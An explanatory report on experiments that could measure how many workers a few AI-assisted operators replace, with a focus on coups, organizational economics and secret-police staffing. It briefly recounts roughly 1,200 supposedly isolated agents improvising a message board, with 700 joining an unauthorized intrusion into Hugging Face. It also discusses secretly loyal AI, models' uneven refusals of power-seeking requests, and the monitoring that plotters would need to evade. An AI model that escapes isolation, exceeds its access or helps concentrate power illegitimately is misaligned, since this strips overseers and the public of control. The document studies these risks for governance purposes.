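# Measuring how far AI lets a few operators do the work of a large organization

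## Why measure how many people an AI-assisted group can replace?

People who seize or hold power illegitimately, for example by staging a coup, rigging elections or ignoring the courts, have always needed many others to help them. Artificial intelligence (AI) may lower that number. AI systems can already draft, plan, analyze and coordinate, which is much of what organizations employ people to do, and a small group with enough of these systems might do work that once took a ministry. Researchers could measure how far the number falls by experiment, using harmless tasks as stand-ins. They would give the same work, such as running a campaign, moving supplies or analyzing intelligence, to a small team with AI and a large organization without it, and find how large the organization has to be to match the team.

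The number matters because, according to an old argument about power, people who help a ruler can also refuse to help. A soldier can refuse to fire, an official can delay an order for a month, and a clerk can leak a copy of it to a journalist. In a passage quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), the political theorist Hannah Arendt argues that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could free one man from needing anybody. Arendt's essay *Reflections on Violence* (1969) cited a forecast that robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years. That forecast was wrong, which is a reason not to rely on forecasts to settle the question.

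*Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, describes the need for people's cooperation as a "natural check" on power grabs. This check often fails, since enough people cooperated for more than 200 coups to succeed between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in mature democracies, though. One explanation is that soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, so plotters who foresee refusals may never attempt a coup.

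Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce, and this dependence spreads power through society. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI would end it, because leaders could fill those posts with systems loyal to one person. Developers could train that loyalty into the systems, so leaders would not have to keep earning it as they do with human subordinates. They also warn of systems secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, and of a few people having exclusive access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design. All of this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025.

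They calculate that if AI systems match the human brain in computational efficiency by 2030, one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies, each working about five times a person's hours, equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. This figure comes from multiplying copies by hours, and it assumes that a copy can stand in for a worker and that a million copies under three people would function as a staff. An experiment would test those assumptions.

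Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on July 2, 2026, calls the mechanism "coalition substitution and institutional capture". The coalition is the people whose cooperation a power-seeker used to need, such as employees, soldiers, bureaucrats, judges and intelligence officers. Substitution happens when AI takes over most of their roles. Society then loses much of the protection of having individuals who can object, and a leader can more easily extend control alone.

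In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs treat the inner and outer parts of the coalition separately. Heads of state rely on an inner circle of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could depose them, and on ordinary people, who can bargain with their labor, their market power and their service in the armed forces. AI could reduce a leader's dependence on one group without reducing it on the other. For example, a system that replaces four hundred junior analysts would leave the generals as able to depose the leader as before.

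*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, extends the argument about substitution beyond states to large undertakings in general. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, Amazon needs 1.5 million, and whoever leads such an undertaking has to convince its workforce that the aim is good or at least tolerable.

These writers all agree that AI lets a small group do the work of a larger one, but none estimates whether ten people with today's AI can do the work of fifteen people or fifteen hundred.

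### From the argument to an experiment

The usual tool for questions like this is the uplift study, an experiment that measures how much access to AI changes what people can do. For example, sixty volunteers might each have one day to plan the delivery of relief supplies to twenty towns. Researchers randomly assign thirty to work with an AI model and thirty to work with an ordinary web browser and no AI. Each of these two conditions is called an arm. Graders then score all the plans without knowing which group each came from. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the two average scores that is too large to be due to chance is the effect of the model.

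In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run human uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. All but one were randomized controlled trials, which assigned participants by chance to one of two or more conditions. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. Six dealt mainly with biology, and seven examined in some way what an attacker could do with a model's help. Paskov and colleagues point out that "uplift" is a misnomer, since some studies find that AI does not improve performance.

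A two-arm study of this sort measures how much better one person does with AI, but not how many people the AI can replace, because everyone in the relief example works alone. To measure that, an experimenter has to vary the size of the group without AI and find the smallest size that matches k people with AI. Suppose three operators (people who direct AI systems to carry out an organization's work) plan the relief deliveries as well as a department of forty, and no smaller department does as well. Then that size is forty for k = 3, on that task and with that model.

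*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a trial at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble in which professionals were randomly assigned to work on new products alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI matched pairs without it, according to Fortune (2025), so for k = 1 the answer in this trial was roughly two. This doesn't show that 100 people with AI would match 200 without it, because the trial included no group larger than a pair. In a department, much of the effort goes into passing work from one person to the next.

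### Work, obedience and authority

Suppose a president wants to shut down a newspaper without legal grounds. This requires work, because someone has to draft the order, find the paper's premises and bank accounts, and plan the raid. It requires obedience, because police officers have to carry out the raid even if they suspect the order is unlawful. It also requires authority, because the bank will freeze the accounts only if it believes the order comes from an office entitled to give it. AI could do nearly all of the work without changing whether the police obey or the bank accepts the order.

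The proposed experiment measures only how much work a group can do. If three people with AI match the output of two hundred without it, they still haven't acquired the power of two hundred people. Stead and Hobbs borrow their definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber, and it includes getting one's way over the resistance of others. Nobody resists in the basic experiment, because the volunteers have agreed to a harmless task that they have no reason to refuse and need nobody's permission to do.

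AI can turn tasks that depend on people's obedience into engineering problems. If a robot can do a police officer's job, for example, no officer has to agree to do it. Forethought considers this most worrying in the military. But AI models also refuse some requests. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models several hundred requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, and counted a response as a refusal when it contained nothing of substance toward the goal. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense and 23.6 percent of those in which the user would take it from another party. When the losing party was a whole society, they refused 41.3 percent.

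Even so, the models gave some help in more than half of the cases where a society would lose power. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1 percent to about 35 percent across models, so a determined user could look for a more compliant one. However, each request was a single message that named no particular means, and a model that answers one may still refuse the concrete steps of a long operation. Anthropic wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have traditionally required, and to refuse to help with them even when Anthropic asks. If training of that kind worked reliably, AI could replace workers without removing the check that those workers provided. An experiment with harmless tasks cannot test whether such training works, because the model has no reason to refuse.

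The experiment is even less able to measure legitimate authority. Anthropic lists three questions for judging whether a bid for power is legitimate: whether the methods are fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the winner to account, and whether the action is done openly. None of these depends on the size or skill of the staff, so a tiny AI-assisted campaign that wins an honest election passes, even though a huge human campaign would fail if it won by fraud.

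Holding an office also matters, whether or not the holder has the right to use it in a given way. Forethought expects AI-enabled coups to come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, whose orders others already follow. Extra labor may be what they lack. A dozen people without such positions could use the same AI and get the same score in the experiment, but they would still have nobody to command.

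### Is labor what stops a power grab?

A skeptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the number is worth measuring, because a shortage of labor seldom stops a power grab. Forethought itself notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and 80,000 Hours adds that plotters have done this by persuasion. If a few battalions are enough, the plotters already had the people they needed. They still had to keep the rest of the army from intervening, and an AI system that does the work of two hundred planners does not obviously help with that.

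Every participant in a plot could refuse to help or inform on it. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant has a 1 percent chance of informing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody informs is then 0.99ⁿ for n participants, or about 13 percent for 200 people and about 90 percent for 10. Real participants are not independent, and plotters recruit the people they trust most first. The last 190 are therefore probably riskier than the first 10, and cutting them would help secrecy even more than the formula suggests. Forethought makes the same argument about private armies. Building one today takes many people a long time, which makes secrecy virtually impossible, but sufficiently advanced AI and robots could design and manufacture the weapons without any human workers who could report it.

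The reply is strong for plots that need long preparation, and for the years after a takeover, when censorship, surveillance and administration require large permanent staffs. It is much weaker for a barracks coup that a few officers plan in a week and carry out in a night. AI may also create new ways for plotters to get caught. Forethought recommends that developers log how people use their systems, and that the systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Involving fewer people protects a plot only if the plotters can escape that kind of monitoring.

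### What a measurement could inform

Paskov and colleagues report that policymakers increasingly rely on uplift studies for decisions about deploying and governing AI. Measuring how many people an AI-assisted group can replace could inform the same decisions. Forethought wants safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup, which requires a way to tell when that time is near. It also wants developers to disclose what their models can do in areas such as strategy and persuasion, including models that only their own staff use, so that others can react. If the number of people that three AI-assisted operators can match on campaign or intelligence tasks doubled within a year, that would be a reason to tighten monitoring, widen access to the strongest models or bring in outside auditors.

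Legislators could also use results for separate tasks to see where human staff are becoming dispensable. Forethought specifically says that a head of state should not be able to replace the employees of electoral commissions with loyal AI. If an experiment showed that three people with AI could handle a commission's paperwork, the commission would no longer need its officials for their labor, and a legislature that valued them as a check would have to require by law that they be kept.

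Any measurement would quickly become outdated. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people often conflate how well users perform with AI now with how well they would perform a few years after a model's release, once they had learned to use it better. Safety decisions usually depend on later performance, but an experiment measures current performance, so researchers would have to repeat it with new models and more practiced operators.

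As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares small AI-assisted teams with large human organizations on work of this kind. *PowerBench*, from October 2026, is the closest evaluation on the political side, but it measures whether models will help, not how many people their help replaces. Martorell and colleagues describe the existing work on people who use AI to seek power as "largely theoretical". The public record may be incomplete. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons, and a study of how few people a power grab requires could easily go unpublished for the same reasons.

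## Why do large organizations need so many people?

A ministry may employ two thousand people because it has many forms to process, or because half of its staff coordinate and check the work of the other half. AI could take over the forms fairly directly, but it is less clear that it would remove the coordinating and checking, and it may create more of both. How many people a small AI-assisted team can replace therefore depends on why the organization was large, a question economists have studied since the 1930s.

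### Volume and specialization

The simplest reason is the volume of work. An agency that allows five minutes for each of 50,000 public comments on a proposed rule needs about 4,170 hours to read them. To finish in one 40-hour week, it needs about 104 readers, who hardly have to talk to each other. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) calls this kind of work perfectly partitionable and gives reaping wheat and picking cotton as examples. Physical work like this still needs machines or people in the field, but AI could remove the need for people almost entirely when the work is mental, because anyone who can pay for the computing power can run as many copies of a model as the job requires.

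Organizations also employ many people because each of them knows different things. A surgeon who operates every day does it better than a doctor who operates now and then, so ten specialists can produce more than ten generalists. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, an essay first published in 1992, ask why specialization ever stops. Their answer is that specialists have to fit their work together, and the cost of doing so rises with their number. They write net output per team member as

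y = B(H, n) − C(n),

where n is the size of the team, H is general knowledge, B is the gain from specializing and C is the cost of coordination. The best team size is the one at which a further specialist would add as much to C as to B. This is why most pediatricians don't specialize in a single childhood disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, and they would have to visit several doctors to find out.

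A language model has learned a good deal of law, accounting and logistics, so one operator can draw on all three without hiring anybody. That reduces the need for specialists but doesn't remove it, since somebody has to notice when the legal advice is wrong. In Becker and Murphy's model, however, a higher level of general knowledge makes teams larger, because it increases the benefit of specializing further. Probably no more than 15 percent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent of American physicians when Becker and Murphy wrote. AI will shrink teams if it holds the specialist knowledge, but it could enlarge them if it mostly gives people more to specialize in.

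A group of specialists can also outperform a rival who is better than each of them individually. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) illustrates this with coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the reverse scores. It measures competence by the harmonic mean of the two scores, which the lower score pulls down, so each person alone has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI model that scored 3 on both skills would be more competent than any of these people alone but less competent than the firm. Researchers who compared the model only with individuals could wrongly conclude that it would outperform the firm.

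### Communication between people

When every part of a job affects every other part, each person may have to coordinate with everyone else. Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, counts the possible links among n people as n(n−1)/2, so five people have 10 links and a hundred people have 4,950. Newcomers also need training, which takes up the time of people who already know the job. Brooks therefore concludes that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he admits that this rule, known as Brooks's law, is a gross oversimplification.

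Hierarchies avoid most of these links. If everyone except the head has exactly one boss, a hundred people have only 99 reporting links. In practice people also talk to their teammates. If the hundred people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 450 links within teams and 45 between leaders, a tenth of the 4,950 there would be if everyone talked to everyone. This works as long as most problems stay inside one team. If one team's decisions constantly upset another's plans, people start holding joint meetings, which add links between the teams.

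Brooks estimated how long a small team would have needed to build OS/360, which took about 5,000 person-years and had over 1,000 people working on it at its peak. He imagines ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and assumes they gain another factor of seven because they have so few people to talk to. They would still need ten years. To finish within the four years from 1963 through 1966, each of the ten would have had to do the work of 125 people.

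He also describes a proposal by the computer scientist Harlan Mills for a "surgical team", in which one programmer designs and writes the program while nine people support them, among them an editor, a tester, a clerk and two secretaries. AI can now do much of the supporting work, so an operator with AI is in roughly the surgeon's position without having to pay nine people. Three operators also have only three links among themselves, so they don't have to replace the hours that a large staff spent talking to each other. But AI replaces some of that talk with other communication. The operators have to brief their AI agents (AI systems that take many steps toward a goal by using tools, with little human direction), and they have to supervise the agents passing work to each other, which according to Imas and colleagues agents still do poorly.

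### Why problems travel up a hierarchy

The social scientist Herbert Simon argued that human attention is scarce, so people in an organization cannot take in everything relevant to their decisions. The organization theorist Jay Galbraith added in the 1970s that the less predictable a task is, the more information people have to exchange while they do it. A passport office can run largely on written rules, but an earthquake response office needs people who can decide what to do in situations the rules don't cover.

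*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) explains how a hierarchy saves the attention of the people who know most. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the others up to someone who has learned rarer ones, who may pass them up again. Teaching every worker everything would be wasteful, since each would seldom use the rarer knowledge. It is also hard to find out in advance who can solve which problem, so the organization can't send hard problems straight to the experts.

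Consider an office that receives 1,000 disability claims a day and employs 1,000 clerks, each of whom handles one claim a day. The clerks can decide 80 percent of the claims. They pass the other 200 to senior officers, who spend a quarter of a day on each, so the office needs

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 50 officers.

If the clerks passed up twice as many claims, or if each claim took twice as long, the office would need 100 officers instead of 50. The officers send a tenth of the claims they receive, 20 a day, to directors because they can't decide those themselves. Each of these claims takes a director half a day, so the office needs 10 directors, which brings its total staff to 1,060.

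If an AI system that knows as much as a clerk takes over the clerks' work, it decides 800 claims and passes up 200. The 50 officers and 10 directors remain, so 60 people do what 1,060 did. If the system knows as much as an officer, it passes up only 20 claims, and the 10 directors are enough. But if the law allows AI to advise on claims and only people to handle them, a system that knows as much as an officer replaces the 50 officers and none of the clerks, which leaves 1,010 people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) treats this difference between autonomous and non-autonomous AI as central. Experiments in which AI only gives advice can therefore badly underestimate how many people it could replace.

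They write the number of workers that one problem-solver can support, n, as

h × n × (1 − z) = 1,

where z is the share of problems a worker solves alone and h is the time the solver spends on each of the rest. In the claims office n was 20 for officers overseeing clerks. For a director who oversees the better AI system, h is 0.5 and z is 0.98, so n is 100. Raising z to 0.99 doubles n to 200, and raising it to 0.999 gives 2,000. An improvement from 98 to 99 percent would look trivial on most tests, but here it halves the staff.

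The formula assumes that the worker knows when to ask. A clerk will usually ask about a rule they haven't seen before, but an AI system may confidently make the wrong decision on the claim. If each of the 980 claims that the system decided alone took ten minutes to check, the checking would occupy about 20 people, twice the number of directors.

Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that dividing legal work through such a hierarchy raises production in American law offices by at least 30 percent, compared with lawyers in the same office who don't divide it. They call the effect "substantial but not dramatic" because lawyers' problems are diverse and the solutions tend to be customized. Organizations that handle more uniform cases may gain more from hierarchy, but those cases are also the easiest for AI to take over.

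### Contracts and conflicting interests

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) offers a reason why these people belong to one organization. A business could in principle buy every service on the market, one contract at a time, but finding out prices and negotiating contracts has a cost. An employer avoids much of that cost by telling employees what to do. Organizing more people also has a cost, so a firm grows until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

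AI could lower both the cost of using the market and the cost of organizing work inside a firm, so its effect on the size of firms is uncertain. Coase noticed the same problem with the telephone, which would make firms smaller if it cut the first cost by more than the second. *The Headless Firm* (2026) applies this argument to AI using economist Oliver Williamson's model, in which each layer of a hierarchy loses some of the control exercised from the top. If every layer transmits 90 percent, about 59 percent remains after five layers. At 98 percent per layer, about 90 percent remains, so better transmission would make taller and larger firms workable. The paper predicts that firms will instead break up in fast-changing fields, where AI lowers the cost of buying from outside faster than it reduces the loss of control inside.

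Counting only a company's employees can understate how many people do its work. A company of five that hands its accounts, legal work and deliveries to outside firms still depends on those firms' accountants, lawyers and drivers. AI may have made them easier to hire without replacing any of them. A group planning something illegal would have more trouble hiring outsiders, since no court will enforce its contracts. Becker and Murphy note that coordination costs depend on whether people trust each other and whether contracts are enforceable. Such a group might therefore gain more than an ordinary business from replacing outsiders with AI.

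Employees also have interests of their own. Becker and Murphy observe that people have more reason to shirk when each gets a smaller share of what the team produces, and that someone indispensable can hold out for better terms. Organizations respond by hiring supervisors, auditors and inspectors, who produce nothing themselves and also need watching. Copies of one AI model have no careers to advance, and Imas and colleagues suggest that they can pursue a common objective in a way human staff do not. If so, AI could remove the need for these monitoring jobs.

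An organization that replaces employees with agents can dismiss the people who checked timesheets, but it needs others who can tell what the agents are doing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda but may still behave in ways their users don't want. Imas and colleagues recount that during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents improvised a message board, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that groups of agents can divide and coordinate work, but that nobody can assume they have motivation, trust or moral accountability. A person therefore still has to answer for an agent's serious mistakes.

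### What economists expect AI to change

Much of the recent theory concerns the span of control, the number of people or agents that one manager can oversee. A wider span reduces the number of managers on one level, which in turn reduces the number needed above them. If each manager oversees 10 people, 1,000 workers need 100 managers, who need 10 managers above them, who need one more, for a total of 111. If each manager oversees 20, the total is 54. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) bases its model on this effect and lets either a person or an AI agent fill any position.

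AI can either widen or narrow the span, the number of workers each expert oversees. Ide and Talamàs find that "basic" AI, which knows about as much as the people who previously did routine work, moves some people from routine work into solving problems. The best experts may then oversee fewer workers, because the people they used to support knew more than the AI does and asked for help less often. "Advanced" AI, which knows as much as the former problem-solvers, moves some of them into routine work and widens the span of the experts who remain. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) likewise finds that as AI automates more of the workers' tasks, the best span can first shrink and then grow. Under some conditions, the hierarchy collapses into a single layer.

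Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, argues that there may be a limit to how many subordinates one manager can oversee, even with AI. If each subordinate takes up a tenth of a manager's time, the manager can oversee ten. AI can take over routine coordination such as scheduling and reports, but some decisions may still need a person, especially choices between very different courses of action that are hard to try out first, such as whether to run a contested news story. If those decisions take up 2 percent of the manager's time per subordinate, the manager can never oversee more than 50, however good AI becomes at everything else. Farach assumes this minimum time per subordinate and does not measure it, and says that a separate test would have to show whether it also applies to people who oversee AI agents.

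In Imas and colleagues' example the limit comes from how well the members of a firm work together. The best size for a firm, counting people and AI copies alike, is

m* = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1,

where c is the members' average ability to coordinate. The 1.75 is an illustrative number. Competence at the tasks themselves doesn't appear in the formula at all. With c at 0.78, the average for the people in their example, the best size is about seven, and it stays at seven even if every member becomes far more competent. At 0.96 it is about 43, and once c exceeds 1 there is no limit. On this account, a brilliant model that coordinates badly would make each member of a small group more productive but would not let an operator run a ministry of agents.

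These predictions differ because AI changes something different in each model, and nobody has yet estimated any of the models using data from organizations staffed largely by AI agents. Farach cites work by Ewens and Giroud on more than 3,100 US public companies, which had fewer layers of management after adopting AI. That fits with each manager supervising more people, but a company can lose layers without losing many people.

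The size of a firm is also different from the number of people a given job needs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that if AI agents keep lowering firms' marginal costs, production will tend to concentrate in fewer firms. Those firms could grow enormous even as each job inside them took fewer people. Ide and Talamàs assume in their main model that there is always more work than people and AI together can do, so everyone keeps a job. In an extension where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people handle the problems it can't solve. Work is also limited in the claims office, where the number of claims is fixed, and in an experiment that gives two groups the same job.

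### What work an experiment has to include

In the earlier example, a team plans relief deliveries to twenty towns. If each town has its own trucks and supplies, the task is twenty small problems, and a team with AI may win simply by writing plans faster. The result would show how AI handles volume but very little about organizations.

The job would be a more informative test if all the towns shared the same trucks and drivers, so that changing one plan disrupted the others. It should be too large for one person to keep track of, and it should require several kinds of expertise, such as customs rules and medicine storage, so that the large organization gets some benefit from its specialists. A small share of the requests should fall outside the written instructions, and these should not be marked. Otherwise the managers would have nothing to do, and the test would not show whether the AI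 asks for help when it should.

Some news should arrive during the work, such as a bridge closure. At least one decision should be hard to reverse, such as sending the only convoy before anyone knows whether the road is open. Somebody should also have a reason to mislead the planners. A depot might exaggerate its stocks, or drivers paid by the delivery might report deliveries they never made, so both groups of planners have to check what they are told. If either group can buy outside help, the researchers have to count those hours too.

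They could then remove one feature at a time. Suppose three operators match forty people when every town has its own trucks, but only twelve when the towns share them. Much of the team's apparent advantage would have come from work that hardly needed an organization.

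## How many people have coups and authoritarian states needed?

A few hundred soldiers have sometimes been enough to threaten a government overnight, but the Stasi, the secret police that helped keep one party in power in East Germany, had 91,015 employees in its last year. Seizing power and keeping it are such different jobs that their headcounts have to be treated separately. Neither headcount measures how much work AI could take over, because many of the people counted were there to carry guns or watch colleagues, and the counts leave out many others on whom a ruler depended.

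### How a minority of an army can take over

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation where each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Few officers want to fight their colleagues, and none wants to be on the losing side, so they support whichever side they expect the others to support, even if they dislike it.

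Suppose an officer loses 10 points if he backs the losing side and gains 2 points for backing the government, which he prefers, whoever wins. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining it is worth −10(1 − p) to him and backing the government is worth 2 − 10p, so he joins if p is above 0.6. An army of such officers can end up all backing the government or all backing the plotters, in either case because each officer expects the others to do the same.

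The plotters have to push everyone's estimate of p past 0.6, which Singh calls "making a fact". They seize the main radio station and announce that the senior generals are already with them. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, described another common tactic to Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and nobody objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the rest preferred the government, because the others cannot safely find out what their colleagues think.

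The failed Soviet coup of 1991 fits this account. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but the supporters convinced the country that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and canceled their attack on the parliament.

Singh's statistics are weaker support. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that they rest on two correlations: coups succeed more often when senior officers lead them and when earlier coups in the same country succeeded. Generals may win simply because they command more troops. Orbach adds that seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana, and that Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under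 lieutenants and captains occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to favor them. Then the emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put down the revolt, and their support collapsed. In the example above, an officer who valued obedience at 12 points instead of 2 would join only if p were above 1.1, which is impossible.

### How many people took part

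Failed coups probably leave better counts than successful ones, because the surviving government investigates who took part, while a new junta has good reason to exaggerate its support. According to Time's *Turkey*, a former colonel, some 200 other former officers and about 300 cadets rebelled in Ankara in 1963. The group of about 500, which included no serving generals, captured the radio station and announced that the armed forces were taking over, but loyal troops defeated them.

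Turkey's coup attempt of July 15, 2016 was much larger. Twelve days later, the Turkish General Staff said 8,651 people had taken part, including 1,676 rank-and-file soldiers and 1,214 military students (Hürriyet Daily News, *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey's coup attempt*). That was 1.5 percent of the 570,111 people the armed forces listed as staff, according to Bianet. The participants used 74 tanks and 24 fighter jets.

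This count comes from one side of the conflict, and it doesn't separate people who planned the coup from people who followed orders that night. Later purges are an even worse guide to how many people took part. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *29,444 military members dismissed as part of Turkey's post-coup purge* cites a pro-government newspaper's figures that the armed forces, gendarmerie and coast guard dismissed 29,444 members, not counting 16,409 expelled cadets. *Turkish Government Dismissed 22,920 Military Personnel After July 15* (2017) quotes the analyst Henri Barkey, who argued that the 149 purged generals and admirals could not all have been plotters, because they would have brought out far more than the "six or ten thousand" soldiers who appeared.

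Much smaller groups have succeeded. On December 31, 1981, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings overthrew Ghana's elected government with what EAUMF's *December 31, 1981* (2017) calls "a small group of enlisted and former soldiers". The magazine Talking Drums (1983) blamed the president's security advisers, who had received a report of the plot that month but failed to mobilize the armed forces. The "few battalions" that Forethought mentions would be more typical. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so that is very roughly one to three thousand people.

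The 8,651 participants in Turkey failed, while Rawlings's handful succeeded, so the number of active participants is a poor predictor of the outcome. Orbach observes that the Turkish plotters took over a major television station, in line with Singh's theory, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh argues in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* that a coup has to look inevitable, so plotters must also shut down the stations they aren't using. That is far harder in a country with social media.

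AI could write a coup's proclamations and track which commanders supported which side. A handful of staff officers can do this work, so replacing them would barely reduce the number of people most coups need. Using AI to produce convincing evidence that the army had already changed sides might matter more, because it could change what officers expect of each other. But a coup's radio announcement is credible because there are soldiers outside the station, and a small team with AI would still have to find those soldiers.

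### How many people it takes to stay in power

Secret police forces vary enormously in size, even relative to population.

| Apparatus | Who is counted | Number | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stasi, October 1989 | Full-time staff | 91,015 | 0.55% |
| Stasi, 1989 | Informers | 173,000 to 189,000 | 1.1 to 1.2% |
| Gestapo, before the war | Staff | about 7,000 | at most 0.014% |
| China, early 2010s | Internet police and official monitors | 20,000 to 50,000 | 0.001 to 0.004% |
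| China, 2013 | "Internet opinion analysts" | about 2 million | 0.15% |

Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit* reconstructed the Stasi's staff total from the records of its personnel department, which makes the figure unusually reliable. Earlier estimates were far off. Western publications in the 1980s put the staff at about 25,000, and East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, later said that his security minister had told him 35,000. After the collapse, a figure of 100,000 circulated, apparently based on the assumption that the growth of the 1970s had continued. The reconstructed total still depends on who counts as staff. Since 1986 it had included full-time undercover informers, of whom there were 2,118 in 1989.

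Informers are harder to count. The historian Gary Bruce gives a figure of 173,000 in a chapter of Spiekermann (2014), *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, while a study reported in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) raised an earlier estimate of 174,000 to 189,000. Of Bruce's 173,000, about 30,000 only lent the Stasi a place to meet, and another 33,300 reported on the public mood in general terms. But the total leaves out "contact persons", such as school principals and factory managers, who supplied information without registering as informers. In the district of Perleberg, tips from these people and intercepted mail prompted at least 40 percent of the Stasi's monitoring operations in the late 1980s.

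The same problem affects the comparison with the Gestapo, the secret police of Nazi Germany. Bruce says the Gestapo employed 7,000 people before the war for a population more than three times East Germany's, so the Stasi had about forty times as many staff relative to population. But a small secret police force may just have more unpaid helpers, and the Gestapo relied heavily on people who denounced others without being asked. The Stasi did too, at least early on. In 1955, anonymous tips started 30 to 50 percent of its major operations against suspected opponents.

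The Chinese figures, which are now more than a decade old, depend heavily on the definition used. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) cites the lower range. The higher figure, which is 40 to 100 times as large, comes from a state newspaper that BBC News quoted in October 2013. It includes people on commercial payrolls whose job was to report on online opinion, not to delete posts.

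### Which parts were information work

Of the Stasi's 91,015 staff, 43,168 worked in the regional and local offices, 36,421 at the Berlin headquarters and 11,426 in a guard regiment, according to Gieseke's statistics. BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files, explains that the regiment protected party, government and Stasi buildings. About one employee in eight was therefore a soldier or guard, whom no language model could replace. The other 79,589 included drivers, bodyguards and kitchen staff as well as analysts.

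The Stasi's local office in Perleberg had 53 full-time employees in 1989 for a district of some 90,000 people. Only 24 of them carried out surveillance, and most of the others did clerical work or guarded the building. The office had roughly 624 informers, who wrote more than 5,000 reports in 1987, or about 200 for each surveillance officer. AI could now read, summarize and cross-reference such reports in minutes, and could also do much of the filing.

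The officers also held 2,787 meetings with informers that year, and these often involved intimidation. When one informer asked to stop because spying conflicted with his Christianity, his officer asked whether he liked his teaching job. The informer agreed to continue. An AI system could have drafted the question, but the question worked because the informer believed the officer could have him dismissed. The officer was using authority as well as doing work, a distinction introduced in the earlier newspaper example.

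Mail control was closer to pure information work. It employed 2,192 officers in October 1989, of whom 1,676 worked in the regions, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents. In 15 sorting offices, Stasi employees in postal uniforms went through all the letters and picked some out according to set criteria. The envelopes had to be opened by hand, but software could have handled nearly the whole job if the letters had been emails.

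A shortage of labor limited the Stasi's telephone surveillance. By the early 1980s, the department responsible had taken on so much work abroad that it lacked the people and equipment to carry out its surveillance orders at home. In 1983 the Stasi therefore restricted it to wired telephone calls within East Germany and gave its foreign work to another department. A system that could transcribe and search calls would have removed part of that limit. The Stasi might then have kept all its listeners and monitored many more people, in which case AI would have increased surveillance without reducing staff.

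### Why rulers employ more people than the work requires

The Stasi's size was also a poor measure of its workload. Hiring didn't slow after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, although the Wall made the Stasi's job easier. Between 1968 and 1982 its staff grew by 123 percent. The personnel department grew by 406 percent, while the department that watched churches and the political opposition grew by only 78 percent. Gieseke doubts that particular political events explain much of the Stasi's growth. The number of informers was inflated too. Officers won promotions and bonuses partly by recruiting informers and meeting them often, so they had good reason to keep informers who told them little.

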